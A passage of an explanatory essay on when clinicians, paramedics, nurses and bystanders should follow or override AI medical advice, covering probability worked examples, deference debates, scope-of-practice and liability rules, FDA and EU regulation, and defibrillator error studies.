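The instruction's unusual look is strong evidence of a mistake. Before she read it, the odds were 19 to 1 that it would be right, and afterwards they are slightly worse than even. But if the system is right 99% of the time instead of 95%, and the other two figures stay the same, an unusual instruction is right 83% of the time. This is because the errors fall from 50 to 10 per 1,000, while the number of unusual but correct instructions hardly changes.

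The 2% and the 40% depend on the paramedic as well as the software. A trainee might find 10% of the right instructions unusual because she has seen fewer patients. If 40% of the wrong ones still look odd to her and the system is right 95% of the time, an instruction that surprises her is right 83% of the time. For a specialist who is surprised by only 0.5% of the right instructions and 60% of the wrong ones, a surprising instruction from the same system is right 14% of the time. The trainee should therefore be less willing than the specialist to act on her surprise.

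How odd the instruction looks also matters. Correct instructions rarely look like a tenfold overdose, so the doctors in the Imperial simulation had good reason to reject the extreme doses. But 30 of the 50 errors in the table look ordinary, and no rule about surprising instructions will catch them.

### How sure is sure enough?

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, complain that guidelines let clinicians overrule software "when necessary" without explaining when that is. A simple calculation gives one answer. Call the harm of following wrong advice H and the benefit of following right advice B, both compared with what the responder would otherwise have done. If the advice has a probability p of being right, following it gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. Following is better when

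p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B)

The last column of the table gives the accuracy a system would need before this paramedic should follow an unusual instruction without checking it, assuming the 2% and 40% still hold.

| Stakes | Follow if the chance of being right exceeds | Accuracy the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit is three times the harm | 25% | 87% |
| Equal | 50% | 95.2% |
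| Harm is three times the benefit | 75% | 98.4% |
| Harm is nine times the benefit | 90% | 99.4% |

If a mistake would do as much harm as a correct instruction would do good, the responder should refuse an unusual instruction from the 95% system, though the decision is close. She should follow one from the 99% system even if the harm would be three times the good.

The formula comes from medicine, where Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived it to find how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), which equals H / (H + B). In their version, B is what a patient with the disease gains from treatment, and H is what a patient without it loses. The responder's problem has the same form, with "the instruction is right" in place of "the patient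 has the disease".

B has to be the net benefit, because correct treatment has side effects too. Suppose software advises a blood thinner for a suspected clot in the lungs. The drug lowers the risk of serious harm from a clot by 16 percentage points in patients who have one, but it causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients, with or without a clot. H is then 2 and B is 14, so the doctor should follow the advice if the chance of a clot is above 12.5%. But a patient who has bled badly before might consider a serious bleed twice as bad as serious harm from a clot. That makes H 4 and B 12, and the threshold rises to 25%. Two patients with identical scans could therefore need different decisions, and the software's advice may be based on preferences that the patient doesn't share.

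Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the model treats the probabilities and the outcomes as independent. A frightened responder who sees a large dose can easily break this rule by raising her estimate of the harm and also lowering her estimate of the chance that the dose is right. She has then counted the danger twice, unless the system makes more mistakes when it recommends large doses.

They also report that doctors have not used the model widely, because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. Some of that gap may come from burdens that the formula leaves out. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means writing up the decision, reassuring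 the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy. That extra work gives a tired doctor a reason to accept the flag, but it doesn't belong in H or B because it does nothing for the patient.

### When a check is worth the delay

Before she decides, the paramedic can also check whether the sensor is still on the man's finger, or ask his wife about his lungs. Suppose right instructions pass such a check 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. Of the 39 unusual instructions, about 17 right ones and 4 wrong ones would pass, so the chance that an instruction is right rises from 49% to 81% if it passes. If the instruction fails, the chance drops to 11%.

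Suppose following a right instruction raises the patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points and following a wrong one lowers it by ten. Without the check, the responder would refuse all 39 instructions. With it, she follows the ones that pass, of which 17 are right and 4 are wrong, a net of 13 good decisions. Averaged over all 39, the gain is about 3.4 percentage points of survival per instruction. The check is worthwhile if the delay reduces the patient's chance of survival by less than that. For a change to a four-hour infusion, a two-minute check does almost no harm, and skipping it would be hard to justify.

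Cardiac arrest is different because withholding compressions from someone who needs them does far more harm than giving them to someone who doesn't. If compressions raise survival by ten points when the heart has stopped, and do harm worth half a point when it hasn't, they are worth starting whenever the chance of cardiac arrest is above about 5%. An instruction to start compressions that has a 49% chance of being right is far above that threshold. If it failed the check, it would still have an 11% chance of being right, and the responder should still start. The check has no benefit because it can't change what she does, and it takes time. Zicari and colleagues cite evidence that each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%.

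The answer changes again when the starting probability is lower, as in Copenhagen, where about 18% of the alerts were true. With the same invented stakes, failing the same check would lower that probability to less than 3%, below the threshold, so checking can now change the decision. It would gain about 0.15 percentage points of survival per alert by sparing people compressions they didn't need, while a full minute's delay would lose about 0.16 points. A 15-second question would therefore improve survival overall, but a one-minute investigation would slightly reduce it. This leaves aside the ambulance, which the dispatcher can send in the meantime.

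*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) works out this pattern for diagnostic tests by deriving two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only in between. If the stakes are equal and checking does no harm, the paramedic's two thresholds are 18% and 89%. Any harm from delay brings them closer together.

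All this assumes that the check brings new information. Asking a colleague may not add any, because the colleague learned the same rules and will be surprised by the same things. Suppose a colleague would approve 30% of surprising instructions that are right and 10% of those that are wrong. If the colleague objects, the chance that the instruction is right falls only from 49% to 42%. The responder would learn much more from the loose sensor.

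### Should the machine's judgement replace the responder's?

The calculation lets the paramedic count her surprise as evidence. Some philosophers would say that she shouldn't, at least if the system is better than she is. They discuss this in terms of epistemic authority, the standing of a source whose word people ought to take on some subject. Pozzi and colleagues quote the philosopher Arnon Keren's 2007 account, in which an authority's statement is both evidence and a reason to disregard other evidence on the question. If the software had that kind of authority, the calculation would no longer include the oddness of its instruction.

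Bjerring and Busch (2021) come close to this. They argue, in the passages that Pozzi and colleagues quote, that a practitioner who meets her epistemic obligations will align her verdict with that of a superior AI system, though they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. They allow that a doctor's practical know-how may sometimes excuse her for departing from the system's advice, but she then has to justify the departure.

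Grote and Berens (2020) are more tentative. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a skin lesion but are similarly confident. *The Deception of Certainty* quotes them describing such cases as disagreements between equally competent peers and asking how much weight the clinician should give the algorithm. They find this hard to answer without knowing how the algorithm reached its result, but they think deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice" because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts' opinions.

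The case for deferring is stronger than it may sound. In the first table, a paramedic who follows every instruction carries out 50 wrong ones. One who refuses everything unusual avoids 20 of those but also refuses 19 right ones, so her judgement achieves almost nothing. With the 99% system, she would avoid 4 wrong instructions and refuse about 20 right ones. People also tend to give their own opinions too much weight, as did the dermatologists who ignored an AI more accurate than they were. Pozzi and colleagues reject blanket deference but cite the Smiler roller coaster crash at Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They concede that hardly anyone has documented similar accidents with medical AI.

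The most serious problem with deferring to the system is that a responder rarely knows its error rate for cases like the one in front of her. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that published performance figures do not apply to an individual case. A model's mistakes can affect a whole subgroup of patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's mistakes are mostly peculiar to that doctor. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of software that might do well on typical bone marrow cells but fail on the variants most common in aggressive disease.

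Differences in accuracy between patients can greatly change the paramedic's calculation. A system that is right 95% of the time could be right for 99% of common patients, who make up nine-tenths of the total, and for only 59% of the rest. If, as before, 2% of right instructions and 40% of wrong ones look unusual, an unusual instruction would be right 83% of the time for a common patient and 7% of the time for a rare one, although the average is 49%. A paramedic who knew which kind of patient she had would follow the unusual instruction for the common patient and refuse it for the rare one. If she deferred in both cases, she would probably treat the rare patient wrongly.

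A system could help by reporting its confidence in each case. Gitau explains that a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. He also argues that a model should decline to answer when its confidence is too low. But he notes that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. Even a model that is well calibrated overall can be badly overconfident about rare patients, because calibration is an average.

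The alternative is to combine the machine's opinion with one's own. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" that averages the probabilities the clinician and the algorithm assign to each possible diagnosis. If a doctor thinks pneumonia is 60% likely and a clot 40%, and the algorithm assigns them 10% and 90%, the combined figures are 35% and 65%.

Averaging the two opinions is easy, but it doesn't follow Bayes' rule. Suppose a clot and pneumonia start out equally likely, and each of two independent sources would alone raise the probability of a clot to 80%. Together they raise it to 94%, but averaging them still gives 80%. If both sources rely on the same scan, 94% is too high. The correct answer depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which the doctor may not know. She may not know her own error rate either, so the main objection to deference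 applies to weighing as well. But weighing at least lets her use what she does know, such as that her patient is unlike most.

### Calling another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that the machine is a peer. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one convinces the other or both see that they need more evidence. A machine can't do this, because a doctor's arguments don't change its output. The doctor in charge shouldn't ignore the machine's diagnosis, but she can't argue with it either, and the burden of proof falls on her.

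Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes a diagnosis first. If the machine's diagnosis matches hers, no further step is needed, and if it contradicts hers, a second doctor gives an opinion. They support this with an analogy in which a doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say we would not let the first doctor simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

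Kempt and Nagel's analogy seems weaker than they suggest. The first doctor could adopt her colleague's diagnosis and take responsibility for it, and if the colleague was usually right, her patient would probably be better off. Kempt and Nagel would answer that a good record doesn't explain why this particular diagnosis is correct, so adopting it would settle the decision without resolving the disagreement. That is true, and it matters to a doctor who has to account for her decision, but a patient in danger needs the correct treatment more than a resolved disagreement.

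Time is a more practical problem. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a clot in the lungs needs prompt treatment and that finding another doctor delays it. The second doctor may also propose a third treatment, which leaves everyone more uncertain. Kempt and Nagel limit the rule to places where experts are available, and accept that elsewhere the need for care outweighs the risk of misdiagnosis.

Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, argue that agreement between a doctor and a machine needs justifying as much as disagreement does, because they may both be wrong. The first table supports them, since most of the wrong instructions looked ordinary. It also partly supports Kempt and Nagel's rule, because an ordinary-looking instruction is right 97% of the time and an unusual one 49%. If a hospital can spare a second doctor for only a few cases, these figures justify using the rule to prioritise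 the unusual ones, but they don't show that agreement is safe.

The rule also depends on the doctor committing to an answer first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel admit that doctors may be tempted to look at the machine's diagnosis and then match their own to it. They suggest an appeal to professional ethics and software that responds only after the doctor has given a diagnosis. The software seems more dependable than the appeal.

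### Using part of the advice

Pozzi and colleagues think all these positions are too quick to decide whose judgment should prevail. They describe an imaginary doctor, Parker, whose 75-year-old patient has a small clot in the lungs, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinner, but Parker prefers to give none and watch the patient closely. Untreated clots in the lungs can kill up to 30% of patients, but very small ones don't always need treatment, and the guidelines leave the decision to the doctor.

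Neither the system nor Parker has to be mistaken. The system can compare the patient with many similar ones, while Parker has seen that the patient is stable and heard about a bad experience with blood thinners. The system's advice is meant to prevent a clot, and Parker is trying to avoid a bleed. She might settle on a short course of the drug, which she wouldn't have considered without the system's advice. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure could handle every such disagreement.

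They are probably right about Parker, who has time to think and several treatments to choose from. Their conclusion is much less useful to a responder who has a minute and two options, and needs a default even if it is sometimes wrong. A compromise can also be worse than either plan. Half a dose might be too little to treat the clot but enough to cause a bleed.

A partial step makes sense when its effect shows quickly and the responder can undo it, as with noradrenaline. If the paramedic turns the breathless man's oxygen down only a little, wrong advice does much less harm, so the paramedic can try it with less confidence that it's right. A dispatcher who doubts an alert can't take a partial step, because weak chest compressions won't keep the patient alive.

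## Who may give the order, and who is liable?

Suppose the paramedic with the breathless patient decides that the instruction to turn down his oxygen is probably right. She still has to ask whether she is allowed to follow it. She probably is, because adjusting oxygen is routine for her, unless her service's protocol forbids it. But if the software told her to do something outside her normal work, she might have no authority to do it, even if she was right that the patient needed it.

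### What a paramedic is allowed to do

In the United States, each state decides what ambulance staff may do. Many states base their rules on the National Association of State EMS (emergency medical services) Officials' *National EMS Scope of Practice Model 2019*. Under this model, a paramedic may use a skill only if she has trained in it, has shown that she is competent, holds a state licence that covers it, and has authorisation from her service's medical director, who is a doctor.

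Software can't give a responder permission to perform a treatment. In the model's example, a paramedic learned to stitch wounds in the military. He has the training and the competence, but stitching is not a core skill for civilian paramedics, so he may not do it without special approval from the state and his medical director. Even a sensible recommendation from software would not change that. Under the model, only paramedics may treat a collapsed lung by putting a needle into the chest to release trapped air. An emergency medical technician, who has less training, could not do this even if software had correctly identified the problem and no paramedic was nearby.

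A medical director usually directs crews through written protocols, which the standards organisation ASTM (2022) calls off-line direction. A doctor may also instruct a crew directly, for example by radio, which ASTM calls on-line direction. A paramedic who wants to follow an AI instruction that conflicts with her protocol would therefore have to reach a doctor who agrees with it. The doctor's order would give her the authority that the AI lacked, provided her licence covers the treatment.

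The call takes time that some patients don't have. A medical director who expects crews to use such software would do better to decide beforehand which of its instructions they may follow without calling. Such rules have changed before. Medical directors wanted even the least-trained responders to use naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, before their training and licences allowed it, and in many places those responders may now carry it. In most states, a medical director can obtain an exception by showing a need and a plan for keeping patients safe.

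The model also separates what a responder is allowed to do from what she should do. Scope of practice sets what she is allowed to do, and exceeding it is a criminal offence. The standard of care sets what she should do, based on what a reasonable colleague would have done in similar circumstances, and falling short of it can lead to a civil claim. A paramedic who follows a correct instruction outside her scope might save the patient and still commit an offence. If she refuses a correct instruction within her scope, she hasn't exceeded it but could face a civil claim.

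Paramedics hold their own licences, which the state can restrict or remove. The National Association of State EMS Officials rejects the idea that they work under the medical director's licence. The director is accountable for supervising them, not for each thing they do. By that logic, a director who put a program's advice into the protocol without checking it could be liable for poor supervision, while the paramedic would remain responsible for her own actions.

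### Nurses who need permission to refuse

Software has no authority over a nurse, but a hospital can give the software's alerts much the same force as an order by writing a policy about them.

A few years ago Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that, because her kidneys were failing, the fluid could end up in her lungs. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

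In the Associated Press's 2025 account of the same case, published in the Manila Bulletin as *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the patient did receive fluid after the doctor stepped in, but slowly. In both accounts, a supervisor relied on the protocol to overrule a nurse who had examined the patient.

The alert may well have been correct. Hart objected to the fluid, not the diagnosis, and a patient can have both sepsis and failing kidneys. The hospital's protocol, not the software, called for the fluid. It prescribed the same treatment for every alert, and a supervisor applied it without making an exception. It is also uncertain what would have happened if Hart had obeyed, since the danger to the woman's lungs was his own assessment. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case but that AI supports its staff's judgement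 and does not replace it.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a 2023 Wall Street Journal report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert flagged one of her patients as having sepsis. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that it had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. But hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol when the system flagged a patient, and she needed a doctor's approval to override it.

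This rule has some justification, since a patient could die if a nurse wrongly dismisses sepsis, and a doctor can give a second opinion. But the rule required a second opinion only when a nurse wanted to refuse. Outside researchers found that alerts from Epic's sepsis model were right 12% of the time. At that rate, 88 of every 100 alerts would be for patients without sepsis, and nurses would need a doctor's permission each time to avoid starting the protocol. A busy nurse will often find it easier to comply. The harm depends on the protocol. An unnecessary blood test is a nuisance, but a large dose of fluid could be dangerous for a patient like Hart's.

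A Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, has a milder policy. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, told Scientific American that bedside staff have to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimates that about half are false, which is a much better record than the Copenhagen alert's, but each check still takes a nurse away from other sick patients. Because nurses only have to check the alert, they can decide that it is wrong, so this policy would have let Hart withhold the fluid without an argument.

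Nurses' organisations have objected to software that replaces this judgement. Slashdot's *Nurses Say Hospital Adoption of Half-Cooked 'AI' Is Reckless* quotes National Nurses United, an American union, as saying nurses do not oppose new technology but will not accept algorithms in place of their expertise and hands-on care. American Nurse reports a survey of 2,300 nurses by the country's largest nurses' union. Among nurses in workplaces where AI heavily directs care, 69% said the algorithm routinely contradicted what they knew to be right, and most could not override it.

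The survey may overstate the problem, because nurses with complaints have more reason to answer. It also doesn't show whether the nurses or the algorithms were right. The finding that most could not override the software is more useful, because nurses know the rules of their own wards. But Kaiser claims its alert system could save more than 500 lives a year. If that is roughly true, a rule that let staff ignore alerts without looking at the patient would be dangerous too.

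Members of the New York State Nurses Association told the City Council in November 2025 that large private hospitals were spending money on AI while their wards remained short of nurses. This is partly a labour dispute, but staffing also affects safety, because a policy of checking every alert protects patients only if someone has time to check. Doctors' associations have similarly opposed removing human oversight from a Utah pilot project in which a chatbot renews prescriptions.

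### How a jury might see a refusal

Doctors don't usually need permission to override software, but they may worry about how a court would judge the decision. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about who would be liable for a flawed recommendation. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Others feared legal trouble if their assessment conflicted with the software's.

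*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors judge these decisions. The researchers analysed answers from 1,356 American adults, each of whom read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with the help of an approved AI system. The system recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with a higher rating suggesting a lower risk of liability.

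*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. German courts usually rely on an independent medical expert rather than a jury, so the doctors' opinions are a better guide than the public's to what would happen there. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

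| | Usual dose, AI agreed | Usual dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, clearly a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

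In the first experiment, the AI's agreement raised the doctor's rating by about 1.2 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the usual dose raised it by 0.7. Participants rated a doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice slightly higher than one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose.

Among the Americans tested in 2023, the AI's agreement raised a doctor's rating by only about 0.4 points. They gave about the same rating to a doctor who accepted unusual advice as to one who rejected it, and so did both German groups. Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings statistically equivalent, meaning here that any difference is probably smaller than half a standard deviation. It is unclear why the AI's influence fell so much between the two American samples, but the newer figures are a better guide to what a jury would think now.

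The incentive to accept the AI's advice is clearest when it recommends standard care. All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected such advice, although German adults rated a doctor who accepted unusual advice only slightly higher. Hart was in a similar position, because the alert and the protocol both supported giving fluid. If the woman had died of low blood pressure after he refused, his decision might have looked like the one participants judged most harshly, even if it was medically sound. A real jury would at least hear an expert explain the danger of giving fluid to a dialysis patient.

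The newer results give doctors little legal reason to accept or reject unusual advice from an AI, so a doctor who rejects an unusual dose purely to avoid being sued may gain no protection. These experiments don't support some legal scholars' prediction that the law would push doctors towards rejecting unusual advice because courts have traditionally favoured standard care.

Hindsight probably explains some of the penalty for rejecting advice. Participants always knew that the patient had come to harm. As Tobia and colleagues point out, this meant the AI had been wrong when the doctor followed it and right when the doctor rejected its advice. Real lawsuits have the same bias, though, since patients who recover have little reason to sue.

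The ratings also matter only if the patient comes to harm. A doctor's overall legal risk depends on how likely that is:

risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of being held liable if harm occurs

Suppose a jury would hold liable 30% of doctors whose patients were harmed after they followed standard advice, and 50% of those whose patients were harmed after they rejected it. A doctor believes that following the advice has a 10% chance of harming her patient and that rejecting it has a 4% chance. Her risk of liability is 3% if she follows it and 2% if she rejects it, so rejecting it is better for the patient and legally safer for the doctor. With these invented rates, rejecting the advice reduces her legal risk whenever it cuts the chance of harm by more than 40%. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both experiments, similarly said in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably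 by Juries, Research Suggests* that a doctor who strongly believes the AI is wrong should still not follow it, because refusing could prevent harm.

All this evidence comes from one hypothetical cancer case in which the doctor had time to think. Jurors might be more forgiving of a doctor who had only 30 seconds to decide, or less forgiving if the doctor ignored an alarm. The results apply even less well to paramedics. An AI's recommendation might help a doctor defend an unusual treatment, but a paramedic would first have to show that she was allowed to give the treatment.

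Court decisions would be better evidence than invented cases, but there are few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Tacconelli and colleagues, writing in September 2026, gave this shortage as one reason for their method. Both experiments also asked only about the doctor, so they can't show how a jury would divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital that adopted the system and the company that made it.

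### How regulators treat urgent advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software counts as a medical device, and a company may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling one. The FDA does not decide whether a nurse may refuse an alert.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from this oversight. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines, and support a health professional's decision without dictating it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

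The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in force since 29 January 2026, says that urgent advice fails this last test because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for a review. The guidance is not legally binding, but it explains how the FDA intends to apply the law. Its examples show how much urgency matters. Provided that the software in the left-hand column meets the other conditions, either it is exempt or the FDA does not intend to regulate it actively.

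| Little or no FDA oversight | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Warning about an interaction between two drugs | Alarm for sepsis or stroke |
| Score for future risk of heart disease | Score for the risk of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours |
| Recommended care for long-term back pain | Recommended care for acute back pain after an injury |

At a town hall in March, published as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials also said that an algorithm advising whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre is a device. They added that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that not every prediction about the next 24 hours is too urgent for review. They said a large language model can qualify for the exemption if it lets the professional review the basis for its advice. A model giving an urgent instruction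 would probably not qualify, however good its explanation, because nobody would have time to read it.

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, also treated urgent software as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not defined "time critical". A company whose software predicts that a patient will deteriorate within 12 hours therefore can't be sure whether it counts as a device. The FDA did not ask for public comments on its January revision, though they might have alerted it to such cases. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the lack of a request for comments unusual for changes of this size.

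The FDA justifies its approach partly by claiming that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the guidance cites only one paper, from 2004, to support this claim, and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. The criticism is fair, because later evidence, including the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, is mixed. But the FDA doesn't need the claim, because people in a hurry have less time to find out that a machine is wrong, even if they are no more inclined to trust it.

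Classifying sepsis alerts as devices does not guarantee that anyone has tested a given alert on a given hospital's patients. Scientific American reports that hospitals often have to validate AI tools themselves. The classification also does not limit what a hospital can tell its nurses to do after an alert, so it would not have settled the argument over Hart's patient.

The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with the right to refuse. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate emergency calls, set priorities for sending help or triage emergency patients. This description seems to fit both the Copenhagen alert and the Swedish software that ranked waiting patients. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse the output. Organisations that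 use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not yet apply, because legislators postponed them in 2026.

Once they do, a European hospital with a rule like the one Beebe described would have to explain who oversees the alert. It could answer that the doctor does, and that the nurse only has to make the call. That might satisfy the Act, but it would be little help to a patient whose doctor took an hour to respond. An ambulance service that required dispatchers to obey every cardiac arrest alert would have more difficulty complying, because someone would need the authority to ignore the alert while the caller was still on the line.

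## What happens when no clinician is present?

A paramedic who doubts an instruction can often radio a doctor, but a bystander has at most a dispatcher on the phone and usually knows too little to judge medical advice. Yet members of the public have taken medical instructions from automated external defibrillators (AEDs) for decades. An AED determines whether the patient's heart needs a shock, and the people who use it nearly always follow its prompts.

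### How a defibrillator decides

An AED determines only whether a shock might help someone in cardiac arrest. In some arrests, the heart's lower chambers quiver (ventricular fibrillation) or race too fast to pump (ventricular tachycardia), and a shock may restore a normal beat. In others, the heart has no electrical activity, or has activity that produces no pulse, and a shock won't help.

The bystander sticks two pads to the patient's bare chest, and these record the heart's electrical signal. A voice prompt tells everyone not to touch the patient, because movement distorts the signal. Within seconds, the defibrillator's software measures features such as the speed, height and regularity of the waves and classifies the rhythm as shockable or not. If it is shockable, the defibrillator charges, and the prompt tells the bystander to stand clear and press the shock button. Otherwise, the button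 does nothing and the prompt is to continue chest compressions. The defibrillator checks the rhythm again about every two minutes.

Some heart rhythms are hard for an AED to classify. Fine ventricular fibrillation, with very small waves, can look like a flat line. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes the opposite mistake in a 47-year-old man. His upper chambers were fibrillating, which does not call for an AED shock, while his lower chambers beat slowly. The AED classified the rhythm correctly at first, but then the slow beats stopped during the analysis and the device delivered a shock.

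### Device errors and operator errors

AEDs record what they detect and what happens next, so researchers can separate the machine's mistakes from the user's. Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, studied 1,114 recordings containing 3,310 rhythm analyses. The devices detected 99% of coarse ventricular fibrillation (the kind with large waves) and correctly advised against a shock for 98% of non-shockable rhythms. Of the 1,091 prompts to shock, 44 were wrong, and operators caused 28 of these errors.

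Fifty-nine of the prompts (5%) did not lead to a shock. The operator failed to deliver the shock in 33 cases, removed the device in 17 and pressed the off button in eight.

The study's totals imply that 41 of these 59 prompts were right and 18 were wrong. People therefore withheld about 4% of the correct shocks and 41% of the incorrect ones. Some of this apparently excellent judgement may be luck, because a patient who starts to move, for example, can both make the software err and give the operator an obvious reason to stop. Zijlstra and colleagues suggest that fully automatic devices could prevent most of the errors. Such devices would also deliver some of the shocks that people rightly withheld, but this might do little harm, since only two of the shocks after wrong prompts changed the heart's rhythm.

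Professionals make mistakes with AEDs too. According to Sadovsky (2002), *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) covers 3,448 rhythms recorded in Boston when firefighters, airport rescuers and ambulance crews used AEDs. Only two patients received inappropriate shocks, but 130 shockable rhythms received none. Operators caused 70 of those omissions and devices caused 55. In all, 81% of shockable rhythms received a shock, and without the operators' errors the figure would have been about 91%.

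In *Inaccurate treatment decisions of automated external defibrillators* (2015), which also covers emergency crews, the software missed 23 of 148 shockable episodes (16%). Doctors judged that the missed or delayed shock mattered in six cases. The software also wrongly classified 25 of 689 non-shockable episodes as shockable. Here too, about 40% of these errors did not lead to a shock, and the 15 shocks that were given caused no apparent harm.

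In *Insufficient quality of public automated external defibrillator recordings*, Derkenne, Jost and colleagues (2020) found that public devices in the Paris area had a sensitivity of 87.6% and a specificity of 99.5%. They recovered 182 recordings but couldn't explain about half of the wrong decisions because data were missing. These studies used different devices and definitions, so they can't show whether laypeople or professionals follow the prompts better.

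*Improper bystander-performed basic life support in cardiac arrests* (2014), a Japanese study of 136 AED records, found that users without healthcare training gave fewer compressions per minute, paused for longer and took longer to reach the first rhythm analysis than users with it. In simulations reported in *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, 85 of 90 laypeople did not clear other people away before the shock, and about a quarter left the cover on a pad. Skills also fade. Dong, Zhang and colleagues report in *The general public's ability to operate automated external defibrillator* that three months after training, 64% of participants aged 25 to 54 could deliver a shock, but only 26% of those aged 55 to 65 could.

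Failing to fetch an AED is a far bigger problem than disobeying its instructions. According to the American registry CARES, bystanders applied an AED in only 13.9% of cardiac arrests in public places in 2025. Among patients with a shockable rhythm, 47% survived if a bystander gave the first shock, compared with 27% if an ambulance crew did. These survival rates are unadjusted, and the patients shocked by bystanders probably had other advantages, such as collapsing in front of someone.

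### Why people accept the prompt

The AED's task is narrow enough for engineers to measure its errors. The American Heart Association published sensitivity and specificity targets for rhythm detection in 1997, and national and international standards use them, according to *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs*. A hospital or railway company can therefore buy a device that has met a known standard.

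The device also withholds the shock when it detects no need for one, so if a bystander attaches an AED to someone who has only fainted, pressing the button will almost certainly do nothing. Many people have practised with an AED on a first-aid course, so the instruction doesn't surprise them. Unlike the dermatologists who kept their own wrong answers, a bystander has no interpretation of the heart rhythm that might conflict with the AED's.

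These reasons are plausible, but the recordings can't show which matters most. The recordings include only people who were willing to open the box, so they also can't show how many others distrusted it.

### Chatbots and the person asking

A chatbot will answer almost any medical question, but its answer depends on what the user types, and it can't stop the user from acting on a bad decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much chatbots help in practice. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024 and gave them written scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and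 four others had listed the relevant conditions.

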